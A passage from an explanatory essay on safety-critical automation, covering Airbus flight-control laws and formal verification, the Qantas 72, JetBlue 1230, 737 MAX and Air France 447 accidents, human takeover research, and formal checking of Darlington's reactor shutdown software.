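| Direct | None | Elevator position | The pilot, as on a conventional aircraft |

Traverse and colleagues give these conditions. Failures elsewhere can also lead to a simpler control law. For example, if the readings are far outside the aircraft's certified range, the computers use only the positions of the stick and the control surfaces.

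Normal law sets firm limits, which Traverse's Paris slides list as 30 degrees nose up, 15 degrees nose down, 67 degrees of bank and load factors between −1 and 2.5, though the 2001 chapter gives 65 degrees for bank. Further limits prevent a stall and hold the speed to within six knots of the maximum operating speed. A pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets the most that the limits allow and cannot exceed them by pulling harder.

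The pilot can take over from the autopilot at any time and has full authority within the flight limits, but the computers block the pilot from exceeding them. In the talk *(Careful) Disruption for Safety*, Traverse (2026) names "limitation of pilot authority" as one of two ways in which the A320 was disruptive, along with the use of software in critical applications.

The argument for the limits is that they let pilots react faster. A pilot who has to avoid another aircraft can pull hard at once without worrying about stalling or overstressing the wings, and is less likely to overdo the manoeuvre. But when the sensors are wrong, the limits can restrain a pilot who is right. Sensor failures can also remove the limits, so the crew lose that protection while they are dealing with the failure, as happened on Air France 447, which stalled over the Atlantic in 2009.

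### What Airbus proved

Airbus writes the functional specification of its flight-control computers in SCADE, a graphical language in which every symbol has a formal definition, and a tool generates much of the code from it. The program runs its tasks in a fixed order at fixed intervals, so its timing is far easier to analyse than the Apollo computer's. Airbus accepted the brittleness that Eyles saw in fixed schedules and set out to show that no task could overrun.

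A formal language makes it possible to prove properties of a specification, but in 2006 Traverse and colleagues wrote that Airbus performed such proofs "still on a very limited basis". Most of the evidence came from reviews, simulation and tests. Engineers ran the equipment on an "iron bird", a test bench carrying the whole system as installed on the aircraft. They then flew up to four test aircraft, recording more than 10,000 flight-control parameters.

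#### Proving properties of the design

Later trials showed why the specification was difficult to prove. In *Model Checking Flight Control Systems*, Bochot, Virelizier and colleagues used a model checker, which searches all possible input sequences for one that violates a stated property. Their main case was the A380's ground spoiler function, which reduces the wings' lift after landing. They checked whether the spoilers could ever extend in flight.

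An early version of the design had a flaw that simulation of the model missed but laboratory tests later caught. The model checker found the flaw and a second scenario that led to the same fault. The team then proved that the corrected version satisfied the property, in a run of about 48 hours.

The proof left out sensor faults, computer resets and communication between processors, and it assumed that all the wheels turned at the same speed. "Flying" was also hard to define. The program already calculated whether the aircraft was on the ground, but using that calculation in the property would have made the property true automatically, even if the calculation was wrong.

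In 12 earlier trials, the tool completed eight analyses. Three of the four failures involved non-linear arithmetic, which the tool could not handle, and the fourth involved several processors. Another study, of 135 detailed requirements for the A400M military transport, found no more errors than ordinary model tests and took two to three times as long. Bochot and colleagues concluded that the method was worthwhile for a few critical functions, on a subset of their possible behaviour.

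#### Proving the absence of run-time errors

Airbus had more success with a narrower question about the code itself, which was whether a run-time error could occur. A run-time error is an operation whose result the programming language leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a table. After such an error, the program may do anything. Astrée, an analyser for C programs, aims to prove that no such errors can occur.

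Astrée does this without running the program. For each point in the code, it calculates a set containing every value a variable could have there, and possibly some it could not. Suppose X is a whole number from 0 to 10 and the program computes 1/X. Because the set includes zero, Astrée raises an alarm. The sets cover every run, so if Astrée raises no alarms, no run can contain an error of the kinds it checks.

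The analyser raises false alarms because it includes values that the program never produces. Souyris and Delmas, in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, describe removing these alarms from the analysis of an Airbus control program with about 200,000 lines of C and more than 10,000 global variables. The first analysis raised 467 alarms, and adjusting the settings reduced this to 327.

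Many of the remaining alarms came from one function that looked up values in a table and divided by the difference between neighbouring entries. Astrée could not rule out a difference of zero, although in the case the engineers examined, the entries always differed by more than 1. Once they set Astrée to analyse each position in the table separately, 11 alarms remained. One was real, because the programmer had written a number too large for its type. Most compilers handle this, but the C standard does not define it. In the end no false alarms were left, and each complete analysis took about six hours.

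According to AbsInt, the company that sells Astrée, the tool proved in 2003 that 132,000 lines of C in one Airbus model's primary flight-control software had no run-time errors. The analysis took 80 minutes. AbsInt also says that Airbus has used Astrée in development ever since. However, *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) still listed this kind of proof among the techniques that Airbus's engineers were validating for future use, although Astrée could by then handle programs of 500,000 lines.

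Souyris and Delmas point out that such a proof is "obviously not a proof that this program is safe". A program can be free of run-time errors and still move the elevators the wrong way. The analysis also relies on ranges that engineers supply for some inputs, and it cannot detect a value that is within range but wrong.

#### Airbus's practice since then

One of the other tools in routine use by 2009 calculates an upper bound on how long each task can take, using a model of the processor and its memory. This addresses the kind of overload that caused the Apollo alarms, provided that the model, unlike Apollo's simulator, includes everything that takes up the processor's time.

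Since 2002 Airbus has also used "unit proof" in place of some testing. An engineer writes a contract for a single C function, stating what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. For a function that limits a surface angle, the contract might state that the output always lies between −30 and 30 degrees. A prover then checks the code against the contract for every permitted input, but it cannot check that 30 is the right number. Souyris and colleagues acknowledge that unit proof also doesn't catch errors where a function was written on a wrong assumption about what another provides.

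By 2018, engineers in industry were using Astrée on safety-critical control programs before certification. But in *Formalise to automate*, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues wrote that completely formal development was "still not quite tractable" for most avionics software. They were also bringing into use CompCert, a compiler mathematically proven to produce machine code that behaves as the C program specifies. Without that guarantee, a compiler bug could mean that properties engineers had proved about the C code did not hold for the machine code.

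Two years later, Airbus required a largely automated process, based on unit proof and static analysis, for all new avionics software it developed in-house. The slides for *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2019) cover the first three products developed with this process, which contained 3,315 C functions. Engineers proved 98.5 per cent of the functions against their contracts and tested the remaining 50 or so. Only 75 functions needed a person to help finish a proof. The slides do not name the products, so the figures may not describe flight-control software.

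*Software is infrastructure* (2025) reports that Airbus replaced traditional unit testing of safety-critical code with unit proof, beginning with programs for the A400M, A380 and A350. Far less formal verification existed when the A320 first flew, so proof contributed little to the family's early safety record.

### Qantas 72: a correct calculation on false data

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth. A week later the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published a preliminary sequence of events. Patrick Cousot, a co-inventor of the theory behind Astrée, reproduced that sequence in his lecture *Challenges in control/command software analysis* (2009).

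The aircraft was at 37,000 feet with the autopilot on when one of its three ADIRUs developed a fault. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew flew by hand for all but a few seconds of the rest of the flight. The faulty unit kept sending wrong values, which set off false stall and overspeed warnings and removed attitude information from the captain's display.

About two minutes after the first fault, the unit began sending very high, random values for the angle of attack. A high angle of attack normally means that the aircraft is close to stalling and needs its nose lowered, so the flight-control computers pitched it down to about 8.5 degrees. The crew recovered within seconds, after losing 650 feet at most. A second, milder nose-down movement followed. People in the cabin were injured.

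Only one ADIRU was faulty, and the control laws are supposed to use data on which at least two independent sources agree. The software should have filtered out the false values, but some got through and produced a command. Comparing command and monitoring channels is a weak defence against this kind of error, because both channels can compute the same wrong answer from the same wrong data. The nose went down even though a primary computer registered a pitch fault.

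The autopilot was already off when the aircraft pitched down, so the pilots were flying manually. But they had not taken over from the automatic protection, which stays active during manual flight. Their control inputs helped end the dive but could not prevent it.

Proofs of the kind Airbus had would not have prevented this accident either. The computers can divide, compare and limit false numbers without causing a run-time error. The model-checking work on the ground spoilers excluded sensor faults. To rule out this accident, engineers would have needed a specification of how the computers must behave when one unit sends any pattern of false values, and a proof that they met it.

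The immediate remedies were more modest. Airbus sent operators recommended crew procedures for a failed inertial unit, and in January 2009 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive on the type of ADIRU involved.

### JetBlue 1230 and the withdrawn software

Seventeen years later, another pitch-down raised doubts about a newer version of the software in the A320's own computers. *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), on the independent website NTSB Reports, reproduces the preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which leads the investigation. JetBlue flight 1230, from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air over the Gulf when its nose dropped. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

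Abrupt changes in load factor injure people who aren't wearing seat belts. Such a change can happen within a few feet of descent, so the height lost is a poor measure of the danger in the cabin.

*Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from the French investigation bureau BEA, adds that the movement lasted about four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover". The autopilot stayed on throughout. JetBlue's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, attributes the movement to the second ELAC, which the airline replaced.

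If the BEA is right about the switchover, the upset happened during a process meant to make a computer failure harmless. Traverse and colleagues had described such switchovers as causing no jerk on the surfaces, or only a limited one. No human override contributed to the recovery, and four or five seconds left little time for one.

In its preliminary assessment, Airbus identified the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor. On 28 November the company alerted operators, and EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued emergency orders the same day. According to AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall*, the action affected more than 6,000 aircraft.

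#### Which version, and how many aircraft

The withdrawn version was L104. EASA's *AD No.: 2025-0268-E* (2025) required operators to replace "ELAC B L104" with "ELAC B L103+" before the next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to get an aircraft to a place where the work could be done.

The current order, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), dates from 8 July 2026. It keeps the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft and also accepts later versions that Airbus approves. EASA warns of an uncommanded elevator movement that, in the worst case, could exceed the aircraft's structural limits. Giving computers full authority over the control surfaces carries this risk.

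The order applies to every A319, A320 and A321 of the listed models, but only some had the affected configuration. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) counts 2,007 aircraft on the US register, of which about 550 might need the change. It estimates three hours' work on each.

#### How far the radiation explanation is established

Airbus also offered a physical trigger, saying that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls" (quoted in Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft*). Radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory, a fault similar to the transient ones that Apollo's restart system had to survive. The explanation is plausible and consistent with a software flaw, because radiation could corrupt a value and a design weakness could then let that value reach the elevators.

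Radiation remains the manufacturer's explanation, not an investigator's finding. Neither the NTSB's preliminary text nor the EASA and FAA orders mention it. They refer only to a malfunction or a software design concern as a possible contributing factor. The NTSB has not determined a cause. The remedy gives some support to the software explanation, since Airbus and the authorities treated a different software standard, L103+, as safe to fly with.

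#### What made the recall possible

Engineers developed L104 under one of the strictest software processes in any industry, yet it came under suspicion only after an incident in service. The change to the controller had apparently weakened a system with decades of experience behind it, so test hours from one version can't simply be carried over to the next.

The change was also easy to undo. Each ELAC's part number identified its software, an accepted alternative already existed, and the authorities could order airlines to install it within a day. If each aircraft had adjusted its own program, there would be no single version to withdraw, and a fault found in one aircraft might not exist in the others.

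### Traverse's proposals for AI in the cockpit

Traverse returned to these questions in May 2026, at a meeting of specialists in dependable computing in Kaunas, Lithuania. His slides describe the A320 as a careful disruption, which relied on an architecture that had already proved itself and on early tests with pilots. They then suggest three roles for AI in an airliner, each with a tentative DO-178 level:

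| Role | How often the crew would need it | Examples | Suggested level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Frequently | Air traffic control messages, document searches, choice of flight path | C? |
| Virtual co-pilot | Rarely | Detecting that a pilot is incapacitated, continuing to a safe landing | B? |
| "Savior" | Exceptionally | Inventing a solution in an emergency | B? |

The question marks are Traverse's. None of the roles has level A, which the flight-control computers must meet. For the two more powerful roles, part of the reasoning seems to be that the AI would seldom act. If a crew needed rescuing once in ten million flight hours, and the AI failed in one rescue out of a hundred, there would be one catastrophe per billion flight hours. Engineers can check a 1 per cent failure rate by testing.

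That arithmetic only works if the AI does nothing at other times. An AI that activated itself without need would have to meet the same target as the flight controls. Traverse's slides suggest limits on the virtual co-pilot and perhaps a vote among several systems. For the "savior", they leave activation to the crew, whom they describe as stressed. The crew would then be deciding when to hand over control at the moment they are least able to judge whether the machine's solution is sound.

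## Boeing 737 MAX and Air France 447: when human takeover failed

The Boeing 737 MAX and the Airbus A330 were both designed to rely on the crew to take over when the automation could not cope. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board, after an automatic function repeatedly forced their noses down and the pilots could not undo what it had done. In June 2009 an Air France A330 fell into the Atlantic with 228 people on board after its autopilot disconnected and its pilots, flying by hand, stalled an aircraft that was still flyable.

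### How MCAS outgrew its limits

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. Near a stall and in tight manoeuvres, these engines make the control column feel lighter than the rules allow (FAA, 2020). Boeing corrected the feel with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). At a high angle of attack, MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It operated only when the flaps were retracted and the autopilot was off.

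Pilots normally use the stabilizer to trim the aircraft, which means making it hold its attitude without force on the column. They use the elevators for quick corrections. A stabilizer far out of trim can overpower the elevators, however hard the pilot pulls.

The first version of MCAS had a narrow scope. It activated only when G-force and angle of attack were both high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version that could act at low speed and move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. A slow approach to a stall involves no unusual G-force, so the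 angle of attack became the only trigger.

An international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to cover the low-speed version of MCAS. Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA about the wider range, and that FAA staff had watched the new version work in flight tests. On the morning the managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about the redesign.

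Two other features made the extra authority dangerous. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on each flight, and the 2.5-degree limit applied to each command, not to the total. Whenever a pilot used the electric trim switches and released them, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it could command another 2.5 degrees, so repeated commands could add up to more than the limit.

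Boeing's engineers had noticed both problems. In December 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS had worked against the pilot's trim, another wrote that a pilot could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but did not consider this a safety issue. At a meeting two days later, Boeing decided against a redesign. It had already built a more restricted MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

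### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. The captain had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the 737 MAX, and the first officer had 361 hours in total. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reconstructs the flight from its recorders and gives times in Coordinated Universal Time.

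At 05:38, moments after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. The captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning, and kept shaking almost until the end of the flight. The captain's airspeed and altitude displays read too low. Two attempts to engage the autopilot failed.

At 05:39 the autopilot engaged on the third attempt. For about half a minute it flew the aircraft using the false data, lowering the nose to gain speed it did not need. The crew began to retract the flaps, and at 05:39:56 the autopilot disconnected.

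By 05:40 the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, so MCAS could act. In nine seconds it moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1, on a scale where lower numbers mean more nose-down trim and one unit is about one degree. The captain pulled back with about 90 pounds of force and trimmed the nose up for two seconds. Five seconds later MCAS started again. This time the captain held the trim switches for nine seconds, which cut the command short and left the stabilizer at 2.3. The first officer suggested using the cut-out switches, and the crew most likely did so at 05:40:38. MCAS issued a third command, but the stabilizer did not move.

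At 05:41, the nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did. The speed passed 340 knots, the aircraft's operating limit. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported after a few seconds that it was not working.

**05:42.** The crew asked to return to the airport. Going back over their warnings, they correctly named the left angle-of-attack vane.

At 05:43, the captain said that the pitch was not enough. The crew switched the electric trim back on and made two short nose-up inputs. Five seconds after the second input, MCAS moved the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1, and the nose dropped. The recorders stopped 23 seconds after MCAS began that movement, with the aircraft more than 40 degrees nose down at about 500 knots.

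### Why the cut-out switches were not enough

The cut-out switches disconnect the electric trim motor from both the computers and the pilots' own trim switches. Using them stopped MCAS but left the stabilizer well below 4.6 units, its position when MCAS first moved it. The crew could then correct it only with a hand wheel beside their seats. Moving the stabilizer by one unit takes 15 turns, according to SCSC, the British Safety-Critical Systems Club, so returning it to 4.6 would have taken about 35. Aviation Safety Network attributes the first officer's failure to correct it by hand to the force needed to turn the wheel. The load on the tail grows with speed, and the engines were still close to take-off power.

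The stop worked, but it left the aircraft in an unsafe state. The pilots had to pull on the control column with an average force of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes. They could have used the electric trim to bring the stabilizer back further before cutting the power, and could have reduced thrust. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), American and French investigators criticised the Ethiopian report for blaming Boeing alone. On the flight before the Lion Air crash of October 2018, a different crew used the switches on the same aircraft and landed safely.

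Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS command as a runaway stabilizer, a fault they train for, and respond within about four seconds. The Ethiopian crew took 38 seconds after the first command to use the cut-out switches, even though the FAA had sent out a procedure after the Lion Air crash. In a 2012 simulator test of a runaway stabilizer, one of Boeing's own pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone passed it to the FAA.

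US accident investigators found that Boeing had tested unwanted MCAS commands without the other warnings that a failed sensor sets off, such as the shaking column and conflicting airspeeds, so its assumption about crew response didn't account for them. Boeing rated the hazard as "Major", less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that the assumptions about crew response, combined with the repeated activations, were inconsistent with that rating. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes.

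### What the redesign restored

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared its return in November 2020. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced the emergency order that had followed the Lion Air crash. The main changes were these:

| Change | Effect | Condition it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of both sensors | MCAS does not act on a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees | Bounded scope |
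| One activation per high angle-of-attack event | Using the trim switches no longer resets MCAS | Bounded scope |
| Cap on stabilizer movement | The pilot can still control pitch with the column alone | Bounded scope, and with it human takeover |
| Monitor across the two flight control computers | Wrong trim commands are detected and shut down | Bounded scope, with less reliance on a human stop |
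| Sensor disagreement alert on every aircraft | Pilots learn which kind of fault they have | Human override |
| Eight new or revised procedures, and new training | Pilots practise recognising and handling the fault | Human override |

The two sensors on flight 302 differed by as much as 59 degrees, so the first change alone would have kept MCAS from acting. The cap matters most for human takeover, because it keeps the aircraft in a state from which a pilot can still recover it. The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure, which is much more realistic than expecting a four-second response.

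None of the changes adds formal verification, which played no visible part in the original approval either. The FAA relied on safety analyses, simulator sessions and flight tests. A proof that the MCAS code matched its specification would not have helped, because using one sensor and repeating the command were part of the design. Trying to prove that no single sensor failure could lead to an unrecoverable dive would have exposed the flaw, but it would have required a model of the aircraft and its pilots as well as the code.

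### Air France 447: a flyable aircraft

The failure on Air France flight 447 was almost the reverse. The automation disconnected, and only the pilots' commands sent the aircraft towards the sea. The 2012 final report by France's BEA sets out the sequence.

The A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris on 1 June 2009, with the captain on a break and two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, and the flight-control computers switched to alternate law, a mode that does not prevent a stall. The false speed readings lasted about a minute at most. Holding the nose and the thrust roughly where they were would have kept the aircraft flying.

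Instead, the co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the co-pilot kept pulling. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the water four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

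The stall warning became misleading. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they were stalling. Neither co-pilot had trained for unreliable airspeed or manual handling at high altitude.

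Human override was fully available in this case. The pilots had taken over, had working controls, and had several minutes to act. But they did not understand what the aircraft was doing and lacked practice in flying it under those conditions.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had explained why this kind of failure was likely in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder to do well.

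Manual skill fades without use, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be good at manual control. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people build it by acting and seeing the results. Yet the operator takes over only when something has gone wrong, and the task then requires more skill than usual. People also cannot watch closely for long when almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert them to problems, but somebody must still notice if the alarm fails.

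Bainbridge also warned that a good controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. Her argument implies that designers cannot treat the quality of the human backup as constant, because it depends on how often the automation fails. Automation could still make flying safer overall.

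### What experiments show

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler, 2014) supports part of the argument. In the study, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying and instrument-scanning skills were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks usually left to automation, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. This matches Air France 447 rather well, where the crew's main failure was in diagnosing the problem.

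More recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI before and after their four Polish centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. If the effect is real, it appeared within months, among doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

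Researchers have measured takeover times mostly in cars. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers resuming control from automation and found an average of roughly three seconds. But when Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over without any urgency, they took from about 2 to 26 seconds. Drivers react faster in an emergency, so the upper figure can't be used to predict a crash rate. Still, a safety case built on the average response fails for the slowest people, and Boeing's four-second assumption had the same weakness. Touching the controls is also only the start of a takeover, and the Air France co-pilot's takeover failed even though he responded immediately.

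### Training, displays and gradual handover

Better training can help keep pilots ready to take over, but its form matters. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies from their regular training. The pilots did well when the emergency came in the familiar way and much less consistently when it came as a surprise. Landman and colleagues (2018) trained two groups of ten pilots and found that the group given varied, unpredictable exercises coped better with a surprise test than the group given predictable ones. Such training can prepare pilots for surprise in general, but it cannot cover a function missing from the manual, as MCAS was.

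Better displays can help pilots work out what has gone wrong. After Air France 447, the BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring an angle-of-attack indicator that pilots can read directly. The 737 MAX had an alert for disagreement between its two angle-of-attack sensors, but before the redesign it worked only on aircraft whose airlines had chosen an optional indicator. These displays help explain the other warnings, but they also give pilots one more thing to read when they are already busy.

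With a gradual handover, the computers on Air France 447 could in principle have held pitch and thrust steady for a minute while warning the crew that the airspeed was unreliable. But automation with failed sensors may be unable to identify which data are reliable. Flight 302's autopilot stayed engaged for half a minute on a false angle of attack and steered the aircraft towards the ground. A gradual handover therefore needs a simple fallback that does not rely on the failed sensor.

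## Nuclear reactor shutdown systems

A nuclear reactor has a simple fallback that an airliner in flight lacks, because its operators can stop it. A protection system, separate from the equipment that runs the reactor day to day, measures a limited number of quantities and shuts the reactor down, or "trips" it, when one of them crosses a limit. Shutdown systems come closer than aircraft to meeting all three conditions. They have a narrow job, engineers in Canada and Britain have checked their code against mathematical specifications, and operators can trip the reactor whenever they choose, though by design they have much less power to prevent a trip.

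### Why control and protection are separate

Running a reactor is complicated because the control system has to follow the demand for electricity, allow for changes in the fuel, and keep many temperatures, pressures and flows near their targets. Deciding when to shut it down is much simpler. Kelly's *Parnas Tables* describes the shutdown computers at Darlington, a four-reactor station east of Toronto, which read instruments and output a go or no-go signal. Most of their calculations are simple, such as checking that a reading is between a lower and an upper limit.

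Wassyng and Lawford explain in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods* that Canada requires reactor shutdown systems to be separate from control systems. This separation keeps a control fault that drives the power up from also disabling the shutdown. It also lets engineers examine the protection software without examining everything else in the plant. Darlington also has separate computers for displays and testing, so the trip computers deal only with safety.

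*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) describes the two shutdown systems in each Darlington reactor. One drops 32 neutron-absorbing rods into the core, using springs and gravity. The other injects gadolinium nitrate solution, which also absorbs neutrons, through eight nozzles. The two systems use different computers, programming languages and sensors. Both monitor the neutron flux, which indicates the reactor's power, and a few pressures, flows and water levels. Each system has to detect every accident on the designers' list by two different measurements.

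Shutting down a reactor ends the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 per cent of full power. Shutdown therefore leads to a safe state only if cooling continues.

### Missed trips and false trips

A protection system can fail by missing an emergency or by tripping without one. A false trip costs money, puts the plant through a sudden change and makes it depend on its cooling systems. Designers balance the two risks by having several channels, each with its own sensors and electronics, vote on whether to trip. Sizewell B, a British reactor from the 1990s, has four channels and trips when any two of them call for it.

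Suppose each channel has a 1 per cent chance of missing a real emergency, and the channels fail independently. The two-out-of-four system misses the emergency only if at least three channels miss it:

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004, or about 1 in 250,000

Suppose each channel also has a 1 per cent chance of calling for a trip without reason during some period. A false trip needs at least two such calls at once:

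6 × 0.01² × 0.99² + 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,700

The same assumptions give these results for other voting rules:

| Channels that must call for a trip | Chance of a missed trip | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Any one of four | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 25 |
| Any two of four | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Any two of three | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
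| All four | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 million |

A two-out-of-four system is also convenient for maintenance. When technicians take one channel out of service, the other three operate as a two-out-of-three system.

If one miss in twenty instead came from a cause shared by all four channels, such as a software error, the system would miss about 1 emergency in 2,000, more than a hundred times the calculated rate.

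Darlington's two shutdown systems each have three channels but combine their votes differently. In the rod system, relays outside the computers trip the reactor when any two channels signal a trip, even if they are responding to different measurements. The injection system requires two channels to signal a trip on the same measurement. The rod system should therefore miss fewer emergencies but cause more false trips.

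Each Darlington system may be unavailable for at most a thousandth of the time, or just under nine hours a year, which is a modest target by aviation's standards. Testing can provide evidence that a system meets such a target if it only has to respond to occasional emergencies. If the system responded correctly to about 3,000 simulated emergencies, chosen at random from a realistic range, that would show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000.

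Multiplying the figures for the two systems to claim one miss in a million assumes that the systems fail independently, which Butler and Finelli doubted. In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, written for a study group that advised Britain's nuclear safety committee, Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) call claims of extremely high reliability on that basis "not believable".

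### Darlington: software that nobody could review

The shutdown systems at Darlington were the first in Canada to make the whole trip decision in software. Ontario Hydro, the provincial electricity company, and AECL, the reactor's developer, expected software to be cheaper and easier to change late in the project. In June 1982 the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, said it had no objection in principle but asked them to keep the system as simple as earlier ones.

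By 1987 the board had serious doubts about the software. Its auditors had found that the developers sometimes departed from their own plan, and the board was concerned that they had begun coding before issuing the specification. The developers had tested the software extensively and it seemed to work, but many design documents did not exist, and the board could not tell whether the code met the requirements. The board hired David Parnas, a software researcher then at Queen's University in Ontario, who recommended restructuring the program.

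Ontario Hydro and AECL disagreed. They had modelled the software on a hardware shutdown system at an older station, knew of no safety-related faults in it, and thought a rewrite might introduce some. The board consulted specialists in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, who all advised that there might be a serious problem. Ontario Hydro's internal review also concluded that the software fell short of its original design standards. As a compromise, Parnas proposed in January 1989 to leave the code largely as it was and compare it mathematically with the requirements.

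The work, almost all of it by hand, had four steps:

1. One team rewrote the requirements as tables, which gave the correct output for every combination of conditions.
2. Another team worked backwards from the code. For each subprogram it made a table showing how the outputs depended on the inputs, with all the intermediate variables eliminated.
3. A further team compared the two sets of tables. Where they differed, it worked out whether the difference would change the system's behaviour.
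4. The developers presented the results to the regulator in a walk-through led by an independent consultant.

An example from the later redesign shows why tables help. Operators use two buttons to request or cancel a special limit on neutron power. Wassyng and Lawford give the rule, slightly simplified here:

| ON button | OFF button | Special limit |
|---|---|---|
| Not pressed | Not pressed | No change |
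| Not pressed | Pressed | Cancelled |
| Pressed | Not pressed | Requested |
| Pressed | Pressed | Requested |

A sentence such as "the ON button requests the limit and the OFF button cancels it" leaves the last row open. The table format does not allow such gaps. If C₁ to Cₙ are the conditions in the rows, no two may be true together, and at least one must always be true:

Cᵢ ∧ Cⱼ = false for every i ≠ j

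C₁ ∨ C₂ ∨ … ∨ Cₙ = true

Suppose the code instead checked the OFF button first and canceled the limit if it was pressed. The table derived from that code would match the first three rows and differ in the fourth. A tester would find the error only if they thought to press both buttons at once, but comparing the tables covers all four cases.

According to Parnas, the comparison uncovered a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed. The error came from an ambiguity in the documents. Craigen and colleagues report that the developers changed the code in the few cases where a discrepancy affected safety. Participants still disagreed about the benefit. Dominic Chan of AECL, who led the rewriting of the requirements, found the tables useful but thought the proofs did little except convince the regulator. Kelly, who worked on the project 60 to 70 hours a week for a year, concluded that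 it had produced "no increase in safety".

Kelly also objected that the method ignored the compiler, the small operating system and timing. The team did analyse some timing-related processes separately.

### The cost of proving it afterwards

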